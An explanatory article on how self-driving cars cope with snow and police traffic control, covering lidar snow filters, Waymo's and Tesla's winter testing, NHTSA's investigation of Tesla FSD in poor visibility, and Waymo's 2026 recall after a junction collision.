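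The error across the road matters most for staying in lane. A car 1.85 metres wide, centred in a 3.5-metre lane, has about 83 centimetres of room on each side. If the errors follow a bell curve, an average error of 62.9 centimetres would put the car over the line about 19 percent of the time, even with perfect steering. With an average error of 9.4 centimetres, this would practically never happen.

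They also tested whether the software could recover from a bad starting guess. They randomly shifted the assumed position by up to 10 metres and had the software search for the right one. It usually got back to within half a metre of the true position, in snow as well as in clear weather. The size of the shift made no difference as long as the search area included the true position.

The results are impressive, but they come from very little driving in snow. Wolcott's thesis covers about 540 kilometres of driving, with only one 3-kilometre run in snow, on 17 December 2013. The 2015 paper apparently used the same run. The team had mapped the route only four weeks earlier, and there were plenty of buildings along it to match against the map.

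A person drove the vehicle, a different research platform called the TORC ByWire XGV, while the software only estimated its position. The experiment therefore does not show whether the car could have held its lane on a slippery surface, where the tyres may not follow the planned path.

The researchers estimated the car's true position by aligning the lidar data from all the drives offline, with more computing time than a moving car would have. They assumed that this reference was about ten times more accurate than the results they were judging, and checked by eye that the aligned scans agreed.

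The result is most doubtful on open roads. Wolcott found height matching least effective on highways, where brightness matching did better and large trucks sometimes hid roadside structures. Snow on a highway would rule out brightness matching and leave the car with height matching, the weaker method there. None of his highway drives took place in winter.

### Radar pointed at the ground

A car can also avoid the problem by using landmarks under the road. Ground-penetrating radar sends low-frequency radio waves downwards and records the echoes from pipes, rocks and boundaries between layers of soil. The echoes form a pattern that differs from place to place and changes slowly over time. The car finds its position by matching live echoes to a map made on an earlier drive, much as it would with lidar.

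Cornick and colleagues at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory built a flat radar array that fits under a passenger vehicle. In highway tests published in 2016, it measured the vehicle's side-to-side position on the road with an average error of 4.3 centimetres at speeds up to 100 km/h. This is about half the error of height matching in the downtown test, although the two tests used different roads and different reference positions.

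Dry snow is mostly air and absorbs very little at these frequencies, so it should barely affect such a radar. Salty meltwater is a greater concern because it conducts electricity and weakens radio waves as they pass through the ground.

The radar doesn't need buildings or trees, so it suits the open highways where height matching is weak. But someone has to survey every road with the special equipment first, and a radar that points at the ground can't detect the car ahead.

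### Flakes that look like objects

Besides finding its lane, the car has to detect what is in it, and falling snow interferes with this directly. Wolcott and Eustice point out that their map can help to find obstacles, since any lidar point that fits the map badly may belong to something new, such as a pedestrian. But a snowflake a metre above the road doesn't fit the map either, so it can be mistaken for an obstacle.

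A lidar's laser beam is usually wider than a snowflake, so a flake reflects part of the pulse and the rest travels on. One pulse can therefore produce several echoes, such as one from a flake 5 metres away and a later one from a car at 50 metres. Many lidars record only the strongest echo, and Seppänen (2024) explains that this can make them miss an object the car needs to detect.

A snowflake can return a stronger echo than a car or a person if it is much closer. A simple estimate of an echo's strength is the share of the beam that the object covers, times its reflectivity, divided by the square of its distance. A white flake 5 millimetres across, at 5 metres in a beam 2 centimetres wide, covers a sixteenth of the beam and reflects about 80 percent of that light, which gives 0.05/25, or 0.002. A person in a dark coat at 50 metres may fill the beam but reflect only 10 percent of the light,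 which gives 0.1/2,500, or 0.00004. By this estimate, the flake's echo is 50 times stronger than the person's.

Recording the last echo instead of the strongest would often help, since a solid object stops the pulse and a snowflake doesn't. But a pulse that clips the edge of a pole or an arm also continues past it, so its last echo comes from the wall behind. Recording all the echoes avoids this, but the software then has to identify which came from a real object.

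Flakes also weaken the light that reaches distant objects. TechWorks' *The Effect of Snow on LiDAR Performance* reports measurements in which falling snow shortened the lidars' detection range, weakened their echoes and produced more points close to the sensor. The effect appeared larger for lidars that use a wavelength of 1,550 nanometres than for those that use 905. A shorter range is especially harmful in winter, when the car needs more distance to brake.

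The clutter can be thick enough to hide whole vehicles. Kurup and Bos give an example from Hancock, in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, on 12 February 2020, when snow was falling at 1.5 centimetres an hour. Two cars were coming towards the lidar, and a standard detection program, which groups neighbouring points into objects, found neither of them.

### Deleting the flakes

The usual remedy is a filter that deletes points caused by snow before the software detects objects. Snowflakes float separately, whereas points on a car or a wall have close neighbours, so an older filter deleted any point with too few neighbours within a fixed radius.

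A fixed radius works badly for lidar because the beams spread apart with distance. For the 64-laser Velodyne on Google's cars, neighbouring readings are about 3 centimetres apart sideways at 10 metres, but 15 centimetres at 50 metres. A 10-centimetre radius would suit readings at 10 metres but delete nearly everything at 50 metres.

In 2018, Charron and colleagues proposed the dynamic radius outlier removal filter (DROR), which adjusts the radius. It processes each point in four steps:

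1. Measure the point's distance r from the sensor.
2. Estimate the normal gap between neighbouring readings there, which is r times the angle α between them in radians.
3. Multiply the gap by a chosen factor β to get the search radius, βαr, with a fixed minimum close to the car.
4. Count the other points within that radius, and delete the point if there are fewer than a chosen number.

With α at 0.17 degrees and β at 3, the radius is about 9 centimetres at 10 metres and 45 centimetres at 50 metres. The larger radius at long range gives points on a distant wall enough neighbours to be kept, while a lone flake near the car still has too few.

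Two measures of how well such a filter works are recall, the share of snow points it deletes, and precision, the share of deleted points that were snow. Charron and colleagues reported more than 90 percent for both on scans they collected while driving in falling snow.

Kurup and Bos tested the DROR filter in heavier snow. They had recorded drives in the Upper Peninsula, in weather that would make an experienced driver drive differently, and labelled 3.6 billion lidar points by hand, with separate labels for falling and settled snow. The filter removed 91.9 percent of the snow points (its recall), but only 71.5 percent of the points it removed were snow (its precision).

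Their own filter, DSOR, uses the average distance from each point to its nearest neighbours, and allows a larger distance for points farther from the car. It raised recall to 95.6 percent but lowered precision to 65.1 percent. They chose the settings for both filters themselves, so another team might have got somewhat better figures for DROR. The trade-off is still real, because a filter that removes more snow usually removes more of everything else too.

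Both filters were also slow. On a laptop processor, DROR took about 510 milliseconds per scan and DSOR about 370, while a lidar that turns ten times a second produces a new scan every 100 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels 7 metres in 510 milliseconds. Better hardware or code could shorten the processing time, but any delay from the filter adds to the stopping distance.

### The small object far away

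The rule that removes snowflakes can also remove a small obstacle. The 64-laser sensor gets only about one reading per turn from a box 20 centimetres high and wide, lying on the road 50 metres ahead. If the sensor is 2 metres above the road and the beam hits the box 10 centimetres up, the beam would otherwise have reached the road 2.6 metres farther on. The neighbouring beams miss the box and hit the road there, so their points are well outside the 45-centimetre search radius. The box's single point therefore has no neighbours, and the filter deletes it as snow.

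A larger object can also disappear if snow blocks some of its readings. An adult 100 metres away gives about five readings per turn, and flakes might block two of them. If the filter keeps only readings with at least three neighbours, it deletes the remaining three, because each has at most two, and the person disappears from that scan.

Lowering the required number of neighbours would keep the person in the data, but it would also let more flakes through. In heavy snow the flakes are closer together, so more of them have enough neighbours to pass the filter even without that change. Tracking can help, since a real object tends to reappear in nearly the same place from one turn of the sensor to the next, while individual flakes do not. However, confirming the object this way takes extra time.

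Kurup and Bos saw a similar loss in practice. Beyond 20 metres, DSOR deleted treetops, poles and overhead power lines, which return only a few points each. A car needs landmarks such as trees and poles to find its lane under snow, so the localisation software should probably use the unfiltered scan. The software already limits the penalty for each point, which keeps the flakes from doing much harm.

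Newer filters use more than the spacing of the points. *IDSOR* (Yan and Bengtsson, 2026) also uses the strength of each echo and how it normally varies with distance in rain or snow, so it could keep a lone but unusually strong echo. This would help more with a reflective road sign than with a person in a dark coat, whose echo is weak. No filter of this kind can restore an echo that the snow blocked or the sensor failed to record.

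Another option is to leave the flakes in the data and train the detection software to cope with them. Labeled scans of real snowfall are scarce, so *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* adds artificial snow to scans taken in clear weather. For each beam, the simulation calculates whether the flakes would return a stronger echo than the object behind them, and if so, it records a false point. Software trained on these scans can learn what a partly hidden car looks like, provided the simulated snow is realistic enough.

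### Measuring the loss in real snow

Precision and recall measure how well a filter classifies individual points, but a driver would care more about missed cars and pedestrians. A filter might delete a quarter of the points on a nearby truck without affecting safety, or it might delete the only point that showed a box.

It is hard to measure how many objects a program misses because of snow. A program might find 80 percent of the cars in a set of clear scans and 60 percent in a snowy set. If the clear scans come from a wide suburban road and the snowy ones from a crowded city street, much of the difference may be due to parked cars hiding one another. Using software to remove the snow from the snowy scans doesn't solve this, because the software may also delete parts of the cars.

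In *How Hard is Snow?*, Tang, Sedwards and colleagues (2025) use CADC+, a dataset that pairs snowy scans with real clear-weather ones. They argue that a fair test of snow's effect needs enough labelled data from both kinds of weather, ideally from the same driving environment, and that artificially cleaned scans are unrealistic and distort the comparison. With paired data, researchers can run the same detection program on both sets and attribute more of the difference in results to snow. That difference would still combine everything that changes with snow, including flakes in the air, white roofs on parked cars and people in thick winter coats.

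## Winter driving since 2017: Waymo and Tesla

The university teams mostly studied one function at a time with a person driving, while Waymo has been trying to combine all of them in a driverless taxi. The minivans in the picture that Krafcik posted from Lake Tahoe in March 2017 were collecting snow data on public roads to train Waymo's software. The company also told Korosec that it had done similar tests at Tahoe in 2012 with modified Lexuses. That is hard to reconcile with Urmson's list of August 2014, which included snow among the conditions the car had never driven in. Korosec reported no results from either trip.

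By October 2025 the programme was much larger. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) reports "tens of thousands of miles" in snow in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It does not separate miles driven with a person at the wheel from any driven without one. Waymo put its total driverless experience at more than 100 million miles, so even 90,000 miles in snow would equal less than 0.1% of that.

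### Keeping the sensors working

Waymo designed its sixth-generation system partly for snow. The system first appeared in the Ojai, an electric van that the Chinese carmaker Zeekr builds for Waymo. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles*, the Ojai has 13 cameras, five lidars and six radars, and costs less to build and equip than the older Jaguar I-Pace, which has 29 cameras.

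Waymo says that heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear, so the car does not have to pull over. Even a lump of slush 5 millimetres wide, stuck to a cover 2 centimetres in front of a small camera lens, blocks a strip about 12.5 metres wide at a distance of 50 metres, which is more than three traffic lanes.

Radar helps with snow in the air, which can obscure a sensor's view even when its lens is clean. A typical automotive radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, more than 4,000 times as long as the light waves from a 905-nanometre lidar. Fog droplets and dust grains are so much smaller than radar waves that they hardly scatter them. Snowflakes are closer in size to the waves and scatter them more, especially when wet, but radar usually still reaches farther through snow than light does.

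The drawback of radar is that it shows objects only in coarse outline. The smallest angle at which a radar can tell two objects apart is roughly its wavelength divided by the width of its antenna. For an antenna 10 centimetres wide, that is 0.04 radians, or 2 metres at a distance of 50 metres. At that distance the radar may not show whether an object is in the lane or beside it. Radar therefore supplements the other sensors in snow but can't fully replace them.

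### Judging the road surface

Waymo also says its software can distinguish snow, slush, ice and normal road. Braking distance depends on the surface. A car braking from 50 km/h needs 49 metres to stop on packed snow, about 20 on a wet road (μ = 0.5) and 98 on ice (μ = 0.1). Mistaking ice for a wet road is the most dangerous error, and it is easy to make because thin, clear ice looks much like wet asphalt. Waymo gives no figures for how often its software confuses the two.

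The car can also estimate grip from its own movement, or as Waymo puts it, from what it "feels". Gentle driving reveals little, however. Braking at a comfortable 1 m/s² requires a friction coefficient of only

μ = a/g = 1/9.81 ≈ 0.1

If the wheels keep their grip, the friction coefficient μ is at least 0.1, which is true of both dry asphalt and packed snow. To estimate μ more precisely, the software has to brake harder or measure very small differences between the speed of the wheels and the speed of the car. Both methods measure the surface under the tyres, not the surface at the junction ahead.

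Sharing data across the fleet could help here. Waymo describes each vehicle as a "mobile weather station" that shares its measurements with the others in the city. If one car slips at a junction, the next can slow down before it gets there. How well this works depends on how often a car passes. City officials counted 60 Waymo vehicles in 50 square miles of Denver in November 2026, according to Denver7's *State law leaves Denver with little control over driverless cars*. If each square mile has 20 miles of street, 60 cars averaging 15 mph would need over an hour to cover every street once, even without overlap, and a wet patch can freeze in less time.

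Waymo says its system adjusts the car's speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. For a sensing range of 50 metres and the same half-second delay as before, the stopping-distance formula gives an approximate speed limit of 47 km/h on packed snow and 34 km/h on ice. If falling snow cuts the range to 30 metres, the limits drop to 36 km/h on packed snow and 26 km/h on ice.

A car that drives slowly and stops readily risks being hit from behind. In late August 2026 a Waymo van stopped near a Denver hospital and another vehicle ran into the back of it. The company said the van had detected a pedestrian, but witnesses saw nobody crossing, according to CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver*. Stopping for a false alarm would be more dangerous on packed snow, where the driver behind needs three and a half times as much distance to brake as on a dry road.

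These remedies all make engineering sense, and Waymo says it has tested them on public roads, on closed tracks and in simulation. But the descriptions are Waymo's own and include no error rates or test results that an outsider could check.

### The winter of 2025 to 2026

Waymo had planned to learn a lot from Denver that winter, but the season there was warm and dry. The company told Fish (2026), in *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout*, that its vehicles had gained the experience in snowier cities instead, since "what one vehicle learns benefits the entire fleet". In March it released footage from six locations, which Hunt (2026) described in PhillyVoice.

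| City | What was reported | Person at the wheel? |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | Warm, dry winter, but some footage on snow | Yes |
| Philadelphia | Automated testing from December; footage of a freshly ploughed, lightly dusted street | Yes |
| New York | Footage of tougher conditions than in Philadelphia | Not stated |
| Detroit | Footage of tougher conditions than in Philadelphia | Not stated |
| Minneapolis | "Routine snowstorms", according to Waymo | Not stated |

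The footage shows that the cars could drive on snowy streets at least some of the time. Waymo chose the clips, though, and they do not show how often a person had to take over.

The argument about shared learning is fairly convincing for general skills, since software that learns to recognise slush in Detroit should recognise it in Denver too. It is less convincing for local habits, such as which streets the ploughs clear first, and a Waymo representative told Hunt that the company was still learning "how each city responds to snow". Waymo was also still working on where to let passengers out. Its cars could already detect snowbanks and drive around them, but a snowbank might still block the door on arrival. Passengers could then press a button in the app to have the car pull ahead, or call Waymo's support staff.

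### Driverless service reaches Denver

Waymo stopped using human drivers in its Denver cars after the winter. Chuang (2026) reported in *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"* that by August 2026, dozens of Ojais had been carrying Waymo employees around the city for more than a month and often drove with nobody inside. Driverless public service began on 1 September and covered 60 square miles, according to *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* (Prentzel, 2026). The cars keep to city streets. Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that the company had stopped freeway rides in every market that had them, after incidents unrelated to snow.

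On 23 November, after Waymo had opened in Denver, the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* reported that the company was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions. Waymo could carry passengers in Denver during this testing if it kept snow outside the service's operational design domain for now and suspended rides when snow fell. In October 2025 it had promised "clear guidelines" about when its vehicles would operate in local conditions, but it did not publish a snow depth or visibility at which the Denver cars would stop.

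Other snowy cities were at earlier stages. In Detroit, WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026) reported on 10 November that Waymo and Tesla robotaxis were both on the streets, and treated the coming winter as a test that neither had yet passed. Waymo plans to enter Toronto. *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) reported that experts there thought the problems with snow were "not insurmountable" but would take more training data and time. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, planned only occasional manual driving in Boulder, near Denver, through the winter.

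Waymo has independent evidence in its favor, but from cities without snowy winters. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, found that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer crashes than human drivers. CBS News reported that the comparison covered San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. That period ended before the Ojai carried passengers.

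Waymo's record in Denver is short. A police lieutenant told the city council about four minor crashes involving Waymo cars. None were Waymo's fault, and three were hit-and-runs by other drivers. Scott Moura, a Berkeley professor, considers Waymo's lower rate of crashes with pedestrians and cyclists promising, but he said "We'll see" when asked about bad weather and road construction in Denver (KUNC, *Waymo has arrived in Denver*, 2026).

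### Tesla's case for cameras alone

Tesla has chosen cheaper hardware. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system, so a person has to supervise it. In mid-2021 Tesla began to remove radar from the system and rely only on cameras. Using fewer kinds of sensor makes each car cheaper, so a company can afford a larger fleet. Waymo's own move to fewer cameras suggests that it is also under pressure to cut costs.

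A large fleet also collects a lot of data. Tesla has claimed that its cars worldwide drive half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. At that rate, they take 42 seconds to cover 100,000 miles, which is probably more than all the snow driving Waymo had reported up to October 2025. Human drivers account for many of Tesla's miles, and most are not in snow, but some customers drive in snow every winter.

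Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes two further arguments from Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. He argues that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. He also says that vision became so good that radar "actually reduced SNR" (the signal-to-noise ratio), meaning that adding a poor sensor to a good one made the estimate worse.

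That can happen, but only if the software combines the sensors badly. Suppose a camera measures how far to the side a car is with a typical error σ₁ of 0.2 metres, and a radar does so with an error σ₂ of 2 metres. If the errors are independent and the software weights each measurement by its reliability, the combined error is

σ = 1/√(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

which is 0.199 metres, very slightly better than the camera alone. If the software simply averages the two, the error is 1 metre, five times worse. The right weights also change with the weather. In fog the camera's error grows while the radar's hardly does, so the software has to notice that the camera has become unreliable.

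Cameras have one advantage over lidar in snow. By day they work without emitting light, so a nearby flake returns no strong echo and only blurs part of the picture. Jalopnik writes that low visibility has little effect on radar or lidar, which is roughly right for radar but understates the effect on lidar.

The best argument for several kinds of sensor is that they fail for different reasons. If a camera misses a vehicle with probability p₁ and a radar with probability p₂, and the failures are otherwise independent, the chance of missing it altogether is

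P = q + (1 − q)p₁p₂

where q is the chance that one cause disables both. With p₁ at 1 in 100 and p₂ at 1 in 20, both miss it only once in 2,000 times if q is zero. But if slush covers both sensors once in 500 times, P rises to about 1 in 400. Redundancy is therefore worth much less without the heating and cleaning. Waymo's design addresses both, although nobody outside the company has measured q on an Ojai in a snowstorm.

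### NHTSA's investigation of poor visibility

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has been investigating Tesla's camera-only system, FSD, since 17 October 2024. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered sun glare, fog, airborne dust or similar conditions. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The investigation initially covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

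NHTSA is mainly examining what it calls the degradation detection system. This software is supposed to detect when the cameras no longer provide a usable picture and warn the driver to take over. It has to distinguish an empty road from one hidden by fog, which is difficult because both can produce an estimate with no cars in it.

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla's FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Radar is best at measuring the distance to a vehicle ahead, so these cases support the argument for keeping radar.

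A late warning is little use even to an attentive driver. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres a second. If the software takes one second to detect the fog and another to sound an alert, and the driver takes two seconds to respond, the car travels 111 metres before it starts to brake.

Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes that NHTSA had identified by then. Tesla also said that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from searching uniformly for such crashes, which led the agency to suspect under-reporting.

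On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and extended it to 3,203,754 vehicles. It also planned to examine six more recent incidents. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that an upgrade means the agency has enough information to suspect a real and significant problem. An engineering analysis is often the last stage before a recall, but NHTSA had not concluded that the vehicles were defective.

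In its next letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked the company to answer a long list of questions by 12 August. Some concern a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considered particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. Others concern a 2024 change to the "FSD Degraded" alert, which went from red to yellow and lost its chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons for the change and any study of its effect on drivers. A quieter alert may make false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also be slower to notice a real warning.

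NHTSA also asked Tesla whether several public statements were accurate, including its claim on X that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla was responding to a video of a drive in poor visibility. One such drive, with a person ready to take over, shows that the system can sometimes cope, which is compatible with everything NHTSA alleges. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described NHTSA's analysis as ongoing.

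NHTSA's descriptions of the crashes under investigation mention glare, fog and dust but not snow. Snow could blind a camera too, but the investigation does not measure how often that happens. The nine crashes also cannot be converted into a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far FSD has driven in poor visibility. Human drivers crash in fog and glare as well, so the count alone does not show whether FSD does worse. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by weather.

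On 3 September 2026, Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). If its cameras fail in a storm, there is no driver to warn, so the car has to recognise the failure and reach a minimal risk condition by itself. It will seldom have to do this during winter in Austin, but it would in Detroit.

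### What would count as evidence

Either company could start by publishing how many miles its cars have driven in each kind of snow without a person at the wheel. A total for "winter" could consist mostly of miles driven on cold, dry days. Useful categories would separate falling snow from settled snow, ploughed streets from unploughed ones, and slush from ice. Supervised miles should be listed separately, since the person may have prevented some crashes.

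Crash rates for those same conditions would come next, alongside the rates for human drivers on the same streets in the same weather. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles in snow without a crash would only show that the rate is probably below 60 per million miles, about thirty times the 1.9 per million that the Michigan researchers gave for conventional cars in all weathers. A fleet would need about 1.6 million crash-free miles in snow to lower that limit to 1.9.

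If Denver's 60 cars each drove 150 miles a day on 30 snowy days a year, that would take about six winters. If human drivers crash twice as often in snow as they do overall, showing that the cars match them would still take about three winters. A larger fleet could do it faster, and near misses and hard braking would provide earlier but less direct evidence.

The third figure is the number of hours the service was suspended. As with Google's early mileage, a good record means less if the company chose the conditions, for instance by parking its cars whenever the snow got heavy. If snow fell for 100 hours and the cars ran only during the lightest 20, their record would not show how well they could drive in the other 80.

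Outsiders can sometimes time these pauses. During a rainstorm on 18 November 2026, Waymo's app announced a pause in the Bay Area at about 11 a.m., and service was still suspended at 2:30 p.m., according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Someone could log snow pauses in Denver the same way. Mileage in snow is harder to get. Federal crash reports don't include it, and Denver7 reported that state law prevents the city from requiring Waymo to share its data. Under the same law, Waymo certified its own technology as safe by ticking a box. City officials expect the state to consider changes as early as 2027.

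## Traffic police: the Waymo recall of November 2026

On 8 May 2026 a driverless Waymo car stopped for a police officer directing traffic at a junction, then drove into the junction and collided with another vehicle. Six months later the collision led to a recall that appears to cover Waymo's whole US fleet. In 2014 Urmson admitted that Google's car would miss an officer waving from the roadside. The 2026 car did better, because it responded correctly to the officer's signal before the collision.

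### The collision and the recall

The recall's NHTSA number is 26E087. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi* retells Waymo's filing. An officer signalled the approaching car to stop, and it stopped completely at the stop line. Cross traffic then came between the car and the officer. Once the junction looked clear, the car pulled out and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

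A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA in May probably describes the same event, although the public copy leaves out the day. According to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the car was a Jaguar I-Pace heading west in Austin, Texas, with nobody at the wheel. It stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, and moved off after the cross traffic had cleared. A passenger car that an officer had directed into the junction then came from its right. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the two cars collided at their front corners. Nobody reported an injury, and both cars were towed.

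This report does not mention that an officer had told the Waymo to stop, or that traffic had hidden the officer. Anyone who read only this report would probably take the crash for an ordinary failure to yield. NHTSA needed the later filing to learn that the car had stopped as ordered and then driven on before the officer allowed it.

The weather was cloudy, and the report says the car was travelling at 8 mph. At that speed a car can stop on a dry road in about 2.7 metres, including half a second before the brakes engage, so neither grip nor sensor range explains the crash. The car lacked information about a vehicle it could not yet detect. The officers had that information, or at least controlled where the vehicle would go, and they conveyed it through the order to stop.

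Waymo filed the recall on 19 November, along with another about closed freeway lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, puts the number of recalled vehicles at 4,488, some with the fifth generation of Waymo's driving system and some with the sixth.

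Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September and finished on 6 November, so the remedy was in place before the formal notice. By then, the cars had driven without it for at least four months after the collision. TecnoAndroid attributes the late notice partly to discussions between Waymo and NHTSA about how the cars should handle manual traffic control.

In its public statement, Waymo said only that the recall was meant to "strengthen" how its cars handle such junctions. The statement did not specify whether the update lengthened the software's memory, changed how it reads gestures or made the cars wait longer, and it included no test results.

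It will take a while to learn from road experience how reliable the updated software is. In November Waymo was serving over half a million trips a week. If one trip in 5,000 passes an officer directing traffic, the fleet has about 100 such encounters a week. By the 3/n rule, showing that the software probably fails less than once in 1,000 encounters would take 3,000 encounters without a failure, or about 30 weeks.

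### What it takes to obey an officer

Waymo's cars could follow police signals in some conditions long before the recall. In February 2019 the company released a video of one responding to an officer's hand signals at a junction in Tempe, Arizona, where the traffic lights had lost power. But The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March, two months before the collision, that driverless cars in Austin had ignored police officers. Both accounts are plausible, because obeying an officer takes several steps and the software can fail at any of them.

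**Finding the person.** The software has to detect a person standing in or beside the junction, often among pedestrians and parked patrol cars. This is ordinary pedestrian detection and the easiest step.

A uniform or reflective vest helps a self-driving car judge whether someone has the authority to direct traffic, but road workers and joggers also wear reflective vests. Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* what happens if someone who isn't a police officer waves the car through a red light. A sensible design would require less evidence to obey a stop signal than a go signal, since stopping for an impostor usually delays the car by a few seconds, while going for one could cause a crash. The disadvantage is that anyone could then stop a driverless taxi by raising a palm.

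A self-driving car needs to read a gesture over time, because a single image of a raised hand could show a stop signal or the middle of a wave. If an officer beckons with 1.5 strokes a second, a lidar that turns ten times a second records nearly seven positions per stroke, which is enough in principle to follow the motion. But at any useful distance, too few lidar readings land on an arm to show it in much detail.

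Cameras do much better. A camera with 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view would show the arm at 50 metres as a strip of roughly 44 by 6 pixels. Software can then locate the shoulder, elbow and wrist in each image and track their movement over time.

**Working out whom a gesture is for.** From where an officer stands 30 metres away, the centres of two neighbouring lanes are only about 7 degrees apart, so the software has to estimate the direction of the officer's pointing arm to within about 3 degrees to tell which lane the officer means. Telling apart the four roads into a junction is much easier, because they are usually about 90 degrees apart.

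A self-driving car has to follow an officer's wave even when it conflicts with a red light or the lane directions on the car's prior map, but it still has to avoid a pedestrian who has just stepped out. Hogan raises a case in which police send the car down a detour that leads onto a highway where it isn't allowed to drive. The car then has to disobey either the officer or the limits of its operational design domain.

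The car has to remember the officer's order, because the order remains in force after the officer's arm drops and even while a truck hides the officer. The Austin car seems to have failed to do this.

Small errors add up over these steps. If each of the six succeeded 98 percent of the time, and the failures were independent, the car would get the whole sequence right about 89 percent of the time (0.98⁶). It would fail with about one officer in nine, even though every component did very well in its own test.

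### How well software reads gestures

Researchers have mostly worked on reading the gesture itself. In *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues recorded several actors performing traffic signals and stored their movements as 250 sequences of 3D skeletons, each 16 to 90 seconds long. They trained eight kinds of neural network to name the current gesture at every moment. This suits driving better than labelling a finished clip, because a car can't wait for the clip to end before braking.

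Their tests kept some actors out of the training data, and a separate comparison kept out some viewing angles. Keeping out actors is important because a network can learn one actor's habits, such as how high she raises her elbow, and then score well on more recordings of her. A robotaxi will nearly always meet an officer it has never encountered. The dataset is also fairly limited because its thousands of poses, taken from at least an hour of movement, come from only a few actors.

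Larger, more general models might avoid this problem by drawing on what they have learned from other images and text. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025) tested this in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* They gave such models two small sets of video, one acted and one from real settings, without training them on the task first. The models scored between 0.14 and 0.39 on F1, a measure that combines precision P and recall R:

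F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Descriptions written by human experts scored 0.70 out of a possible 1 under the same procedure, so the scoring was strict or some of the gestures were ambiguous even to people. The models still did far worse. Their results are weak evidence about Waymo's software, which the company can train on its own recordings of real officers, but they suggest that general knowledge of images is a poor substitute for such training.

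Neither study would have detected the fault in the Austin collision. Both test whether a program can name a gesture it can see, but the Austin car had already responded correctly to the gesture. A test for this fault would need to hide the officer for a few seconds after the car responds and check what the car does.

### An order that outlasts the view

Suppose a stop order lasts 20 seconds on average, and the officer is equally likely to lift it at any moment. The probability that it still holds t seconds after the car last had the officer in view is then

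p(t) = e^(−t/20)

If a passing truck hides the officer for 3 seconds, the probability that the order still holds is e^(−3/20), or about 0.86. It stays above one half for nearly 14 seconds. Real officers are less random than in this model because they tend to let each road go in turn, but the car can use the same reasoning with a curve that better fits their behavior.

The clear junction is also evidence, though not very good evidence. Junctions often look empty for a moment between one car and the next. Suppose this junction looks clear 30 percent of the time while the order holds, and 90 percent of the time once the officer has lifted it. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that the order holds by the ratio of these two figures:

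(0.86/0.14) × (0.3/0.9) ≈ 2.05

At odds of 2.05 to 1, the probability that the officer still wanted the car to wait would be about 0.67, even if the junction appeared clear.

A planner that uses only the current view cannot make this calculation. Once a truck hides the officer, the planner's input contains a stop line and an empty junction, just as it would at thousands of junctions where no officer has ever stood. Driving on is right at nearly all of those. The planner may be working perfectly, but its input no longer includes the officer, whose presence should have kept the car still.

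AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* concludes that the car "apparently forgot" the order, and TecnoAndroid also reads the filing this way. That is the simplest explanation, but the sequence of events fits others too:

- The software stored the order but let it expire too soon.
- It stored the order under the officer's tracking number, then lost that track when the traffic passed and discarded the order with it.
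- It kept the order but gave more weight to the clear junction.

Engineers could tell these causes apart by replaying the car's log in simulation and changing how long the traffic hides the officer. A car with no memory could leave as soon as the officer disappeared, and one with a short memory would leave after a fixed delay. If the clear junction was the cause, when the car left would depend on the cross traffic.

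Remembering every order indefinitely would create a different problem. The officer might walk away while out of view, leaving the car to wait for a release that never comes. How long it should wait depends on the cost of each mistake. If C is the cost of wrongly going and W the cost of wrongly waiting, the car should go only when

pC < (1 − p)W

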